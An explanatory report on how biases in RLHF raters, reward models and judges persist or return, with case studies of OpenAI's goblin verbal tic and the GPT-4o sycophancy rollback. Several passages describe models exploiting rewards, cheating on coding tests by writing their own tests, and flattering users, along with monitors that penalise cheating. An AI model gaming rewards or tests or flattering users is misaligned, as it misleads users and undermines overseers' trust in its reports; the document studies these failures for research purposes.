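Retraining a reward model on fresh labels from the same raters reduces reward-model error, which is the difference between the model's scores and the raters' judgments, but it does not reduce rater error, which is the difference between those judgments and the true reward.

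Suppose raters give long answers a bonus of 0.4 points, as in the earlier example, and the reward model exaggerates it to 1 point. With a KL weight of 0.5 and a reference model that writes long answers half the time, the ideal policy writes them 88% of the time. Relabelling corrects the exaggeration and lowers that share to 69%. The extra score the policy gains from length, which is the bonus times the increase in the share of long answers, falls from 0.38 points to 0.08. About a fifth of the exploitation remains, and further rounds with the same raters won't reduce it.

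Rater error compounds when each round of training continues from the previous policy. If KL divergence is measured from the last round's policy, the 0.4-point bonus multiplies the odds of a long answer by about 2.2 each round. The share of long answers rises from 50% to 69% after one round, 83% after two and 96% after four, even though the reward model now matches the raters perfectly. Restarting each round from the original model keeps the share at 69%. Real improvements also compound, so there is still a reason to continue from the previous policy.

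Retraining can even increase exploitation of a rater bias. If the first reward model had too little data to learn that raters like flattery, a later one with more labels may learn it. Someone who measured only agreement with the raters would count this as progress.

Rater error needs a different remedy. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends collecting data repeatedly when the policy starts to write unusual answers, but it recommends fact-checking and expert labels when raters prefer fluent wrong answers. Tiredness may also cause raters to share errors. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) raises the possibility that changes in a rater's state as they work distort labels systematically, and that the distortion survives reward modelling and later training.

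Better reference material can also make labels more reliable. In *CARE* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026), a judge looked for exploits in a policy's highest-scoring answers and rewrote the rubric to block them. People agreed with 99% of the judge's decisions when it could compare each answer with a good one from a stronger model, and with 67% when it could not.

With a fixed rubric, the policy's win rate against the stronger model's answers peaked around step 100 and then declined. Two general rules against exploitation delayed the decline until about step 220. The full method, which used the reference answers both to block exploits and to add stricter criteria, was still improving when training ended at step 300.

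Without reference answers, rubric repairs did worse than no repairs on two of three benchmarks, scoring 77.4 instead of 81.2 on one of them. An answer that broke any of the new rules scored zero, which made the judge's mistakes more harmful. On the third benchmark, the unreliable repairs still raised the score from 2.0 to 4.4.

How well a monitor prevents cheating depends on the kind of mistakes it makes as well as the number. The coding experiment in *Steering RL Training* included penalties based on monitors that flagged cheating. With a monitor that was right 90% of the time and made errors at random, cheating averaged 15%, compared with 79% without a monitor. With a monitor that read the model's activations, there was no cheating, even though that monitor was right only about 80% of the time.

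## How a repaired bias comes back

Even a repair that works may not last, because developers replace their models and overseers every few months, and an old fault can reappear each time. The next model's training data may include text that carries an earlier model's habits. A new reward may favour behaviour that older rewards had suppressed. A developer may also switch to a new judge or reward model without testing it for the faults of the last one. OpenAI has described an example of each of the first two causes in unusual detail, but the evidence for the third is more scattered.

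### Goblins in ChatGPT

In November 2025, after OpenAI launched GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI checked it for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked to include them. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and the use of "gremlin" by 52%. The words appeared mostly in metaphors, and the increases did not seem alarming at the time.

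GPT-5.4, which was out by mid-March 2026, mentioned creatures much more often. This time OpenAI looked at which users were getting these mentions. ChatGPT let people choose a personality, and the prompt for the "Nerdy" personality asked for a playful mentor who undercuts pretension. Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin", a rate per response about 78 times that of the rest of ChatGPT.

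OpenAI then used Codex, its coding agent, to examine answers that the model had written during reinforcement learning. Codex compared how each reward scored answers with and without "goblin" or "gremlin" on the same task. The reward for the Nerdy personality stood out, favouring answers with these words in 76.2% of the datasets audited. This doesn't prove that the words themselves raised the score, since an answer that mentions a goblin may be more playful throughout. Either way, training on that reward would make these words more common.

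OpenAI had applied the reward only when the model had the Nerdy prompt. But as mentions rose under that prompt during training, they rose by nearly the same proportion without it.

In mid-March OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality, and GPT-5.4 Thinking mentioned creatures less often. Retiring Nerdy could remove only about two thirds of the mentions, because the rest came from responses outside that personality. OpenAI also removed the reward and filtered examples with creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and it mentioned goblins and gremlins more than GPT-5.4 had, even though it never had a Nerdy personality.

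Employees noticed the model's habit of mentioning goblins as soon as they tested GPT-5.5 in Codex, so OpenAI added an instruction to the prompt. The instruction, reprinted in The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, forbids the model from mentioning goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons or any other creature unless it is "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the request.

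| Date | Event | Time since first notice |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | OpenAI measures the rise after GPT-5.1 | – |
| Mid-March 2026 | OpenAI retires Nerdy, having linked it to the goblins | 4 months |
| By April 24, 2026 | GPT-5.5 is out, with more creatures than GPT-5.4 | 5 months |
| April 29, 2026 | OpenAI publishes the cause and the repair | 5½ months |

The April 24 date comes from an update to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026). OpenAI does not say exactly when it removed the reward, but it had done so by April 29.

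The habit may be older than the first row. Ace Linguist (2026), a blogger, searched a personal chat history and found "gremlin" in a conversation with GPT-4o from November 2024 and "goblin" in one from March 2025. One person's chats can't show how common the habit was, but OpenAI also says it may have begun before GPT-5.1.

No one seems to have published a count for any model after GPT-5.5, so outsiders can't tell whether the filtered training data ended the habit. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the evidence on current models up to October 1, 2026. By then OpenAI had published a note on clearer wording in GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but the note gave goals and selected examples instead of measured rates.

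### How model-written text carries a habit forward

Before reinforcement learning, developers usually fine-tune a model on example answers, many of them written by earlier models. In the loop OpenAI describes, a reward for playful style gives high scores to some answers that happen to mention goblins, so the model mentions goblins more often during training. Some of its answers then become fine-tuning examples, and a model trained on them is more likely to mention goblins before any reward is applied. When OpenAI searched GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data, it found many examples containing "goblin" or "gremlin". It also found unusually many mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

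A simple model shows why removing the reward may not end such a habit quickly. Let $p$ be the share of a model's answers that show it. Suppose a fraction $s$ of the next model's example answers come from this model, the remaining examples are free of the habit, and fine-tuning reproduces whatever rate the examples have. If reinforcement learning then multiplies that rate by $k$, the next model's share is

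$$p' = s\,k\,p$$

as long as the habit stays rare. With half the examples reused and a reward that triples the rate, the habit grows by half with each new model. Removing the reward sets $k$ to 1, and the habit then halves with each new model. If 90% of the examples are reused, halving takes between six and seven models. Filtering the examples helps at once, because it cuts the amount of the habit that gets passed on. These figures are invented, since OpenAI hasn't published its own, but they show that a habit can have a half-life measured in model generations long after the overseer's bias has gone.

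OpenAI's account does not establish how much of GPT-5.5's habit came from inherited text. The model began training before anyone suspected the Nerdy reward, so that reward may have reinforced the habit directly.

Experiments on small models help explain why the habit spread beyond one personality. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two open models, with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters, to show one of four habits, including goblin mentions, sycophancy and cheating on coding tests. They trained each habit under each of 15 system prompts (instructions placed before the user's request), producing 120 fine-tuned models. For each one, they took the habit's rate under the training prompt and subtracted its average rate under the other prompts. A large gap means the habit stayed with the prompt it was learned under.

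The gap tended to be small when a prompt left the model's internal activations close to those it has with no special instructions, which Zhao and colleagues treat as its default personality. The correlation between distance from this default and the size of the gap averaged 0.72 for one model and 0.59 for the other. When the smaller model learned to mention goblins under the prompt "You are a helpful assistant", it mentioned them in 56% of answers under that prompt and 39% under others.

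Earlier training made a habit taught under one prompt spread more to others. Zhao and colleagues first taught a model to mention goblins with no system prompt, then taught it again under a specific prompt. The gap in goblin mentions between that prompt and others was 4.8 percentage points, compared with 63.5 when they skipped the first stage. Some of that difference is expected, because the first stage had already taught the habit under all prompts. But the second stage also raised it about equally under all prompts, and a first stage on goblins narrowed the gap for sycophancy taught later, from 20.7 points to 7.4. If something similar happens in large models, goblins in the ordinary fine-tuning data would have made the effect of the Nerdy reward spread more to other prompts with each generation.

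The same paper tests a way to contain the leak. It applies a KL penalty only to the answers a model gives without special instructions, leaving the model free to change under the training prompt. The researchers tried this on a coding task where a model could cheat by writing its own test. Under the training prompt, ordinary reinforcement learning raised accuracy from 38.0% to 45.4%, but the model cheated in about half its answers. The usual KL penalty stopped the cheating but held accuracy to 40.7%. The narrower penalty cut cheating to 0.2% and kept most of the improvement, with accuracy at 44.2%. The narrower penalty would not remove goblins that the starting model had already inherited, because it preserves the model's default behaviour.

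### A new reward revives sycophancy

Sycophancy was well known by the spring of 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. Researchers had reported in 2023 that people often prefer answers that match their stated views. OpenAI's published guidelines discouraged sycophancy, and its staff had been discussing the risk of it in GPT-4o for some time.

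The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday the problem was clear, and late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt to mitigate it. On Monday OpenAI started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The GPT‑4o update combined several changes, including fresher data, better use of ChatGPT's memory of past conversations, and an added reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the changes together weakened the main reward, which "had been holding sycophancy in check". OpenAI's shorter, earlier account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and doesn't separate the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes.

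Changing the weights on the rewards can bring back a behaviour even if each reward still scores it the same way. Suppose the main reward takes 0.3 points off a flattering answer and users' ratings add 0.7. If the ratings have 20% of the weight, flattery lowers the total reward by $0.8 \times 0.3 - 0.2 \times 0.7 = 0.10$ points. At 40%, it raises the total by 0.10. With a KL weight of 0.1 and a reference model that flatters half the time, the optimal policy flatters in 27% of answers when the ratings have 20% of the weight and 73% when they have 40%.

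OpenAI's checks before launch didn't catch the problem. The model did well on its standard tests, but none of them measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to a trial in which a small group of users seemed to like the new version. That trial relied on ratings, preferences and usage, so it was biased towards agreeable answers in much the same way as the new reward. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* quotes Ryan Lowe, formerly of OpenAI, who considers any use of thumbs-up data risky.

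Restoring the old version ended the episode in days, but the old version was sycophantic too. For GPT-5, released on August 7, 2025, OpenAI scored answers for sycophancy and used the score as a reward in training. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports sycophancy scores on a fixed set of conversations of 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o, 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model and 0.040 for its reasoning version, where lower is better. In early trials on live traffic, sycophantic answers from the main model were 69% rarer for free users and 75% rarer for paying users. So between a quarter and just over a third of the sycophancy remained more than three months after the rollback. OpenAI doesn't say whether it used the same grader in the fixed test and in training. If it did, some of the improvement on that test could come from the model exploiting the grader.

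### Sycophancy in 2026

Anthropic measured sycophancy in Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, with an automated audit that scores models from 1 to 10. Wu and colleagues report that Opus 5.5 averaged 1.60 over roughly 4,000 investigations and Opus 5 averaged 1.77, both near the bottom of the scale. The audit counts unprompted, excessive praise, agreement or apology, so its scores can't be compared with OpenAI's. Neither company's figures measure the share of everyday conversations in which a model misleads someone by agreeing.

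Independent studies mostly cover older models. Wu and colleagues describe one by Cheng and colleagues, published in *Science* in 2026, which found that 11 models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. In experiments with 2,405 participants, those who received validating advice became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair a conflict, yet they preferred and trusted the assistants that gave it. A developer that trains on users' ratings today would therefore face the same preference for validation that OpenAI faced in 2025.

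Besides ratings, training for warmth can bring sycophancy back. In another study in the review, Ibrahim and colleagues trained five models to sound warmer. The models' error rates on consequential tasks rose by 10–30 percentage points, and they affirmed false beliefs more often, especially when users sounded sad. Scores on standard benchmarks did not fall, so a company that checked only those would miss the change.

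### When the overseer changes

Developers test new models for some old faults. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes regression tests, which rerun prompts that had got past earlier models' refusals. These tests check the policy, which could pass them even if a new reward model gave higher scores to longer or more flattering answers. The effect on the policy would appear only after further training.

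OpenAI has also checked a new judge against people. For GPT-5, it used a language model to find factual errors, and human reviewers agreed with the model on 75% of claims. When staff examined the disagreements, the model had usually caught errors that the reviewers missed. This is useful evidence that the judge is generally competent, but it wouldn't expose a particular bias. To detect an old bias, developers would need to test every new judge for it specifically, for example with the padded and short answers that Fein and colleagues used.

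It is hard to keep such tests comparable over time. OpenAI warns that its graders, datasets and policies change, so readers generally shouldn't compare scores across system cards. It reruns some earlier models under the new conditions, which helps. But it has also dropped two of its tests for malicious instructions hidden in outside material, because recent models pass them almost every time. Dropping a test that no longer distinguishes between models is reasonable for measuring progress, but it makes a returning fault harder to catch, because the fault will show up first on a test that models used to pass.

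A developer who rents a judge may not know that it has changed. In September 2026 the Chinese company Xiaomi replaced a model in its service but kept the same name, to stop the model repeating the same action. Xiaomi announced the swap, but anyone using the model as a judge would have had a new overseer from that morning without changing any code. Wu and colleagues give this swap as a reason to record the exact date of every test. Providers also withdraw models. Moonshot AI discontinued Kimi K2.5 at the end of August 2026, so anyone grading with it had to pick a replacement.

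Other researchers keep an old judge long after better ones exist. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (July 2026) used GPT-4o, more than two years after the model's launch, to look for stylistic shortcuts in trained policies, and found that the smallest policy began nearly every answer with "Unfortunately". One paper doesn't show how common it is to keep an old judge. A fixed judge can be useful because it makes results comparable across years, but its known biases stay in the measurements for as long as researchers use it.

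Developers face a similar choice about whether to keep old preference data. Keeping every round's labels worked best for Wolf and colleagues, but their simulated rater could not be wrong. With human raters, training on old labels protects against a fault's return if the raters marked it down, but teaches the fault again if they liked it. A developer can't use a dataset's age or size to tell which kind of labels it contains, and has to test them for each known bias before reusing them.

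### Did these biases return, or had they never left?

For ChatGPT's users, goblin mentions meet the definition of return because they were high in GPT-5.4, fell when the Nerdy personality was closed, and rose again in GPT-5.5. But the models never lost the habit. Closing the personality changed nothing that GPT-5.4 had learned, and GPT-5.5 had started training before the repair. The apparent relapse reflects the delay between repairing an overseer and replacing the last model trained on its scores. As far as anyone has reported, the reward's bias ended when OpenAI removed the reward. Counting goblin mentions in a model trained entirely after the repair would show whether the habit ended too.

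Sycophancy in GPT-4o is harder to classify because OpenAI had no launch test for it and so published no figures for the versions before April 2025. OpenAI's description fits a return of the behaviour, since the main reward had been suppressing it and the update let it grow. Users had preferred agreement all along, and OpenAI had only outweighed that preference. Such a repair lasts only while the relative weights of the rewards stay roughly the same.

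### What a harmless habit can show

The models' habit of mentioning goblins is about as easy to study as a learned habit can be, because a text search can find it without a judge. Even so, outsiders struggled to reproduce it on demand. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* describes asking five models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, what they would like to discuss about fantasy and adventure. Two of the 50 answers mentioned goblins, and neither came from GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.5. The post cited this and similar tests as evidence against a cause in training from human feedback, shortly before OpenAI published its finding that a reward was responsible. The website Arena had far more answers to search and could plot the rise in goblin mentions from one model to the next.

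If one answer in a thousand mentions a goblin, a sample of ten answers has a 1% chance of including one, and a sample of about 3,000 has a 95% chance. Finding an equally rare habit of stating guesses as facts would take at least as many answers, and someone would have to check each of them against the truth.

The same difference makes some biases harder to repair. OpenAI could filter creature words out of its training data, though the frogs show that even this takes some judgment. A word list can't find answers that are too confident or that agree with a user who is wrong. A developer would need a judge to pick those out, and a judge biased toward confident or agreeable answers would leave many of them in.

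A serious fault might take less time to trace than the four months that passed between the first count and the discovery of the cause. OpenAI had little reason to hurry when it saw the rise in November. It withdrew the GPT-4o update within five days of starting the rollout, while users were complaining loudly, although the small group who tried the update before launch had mostly liked it.
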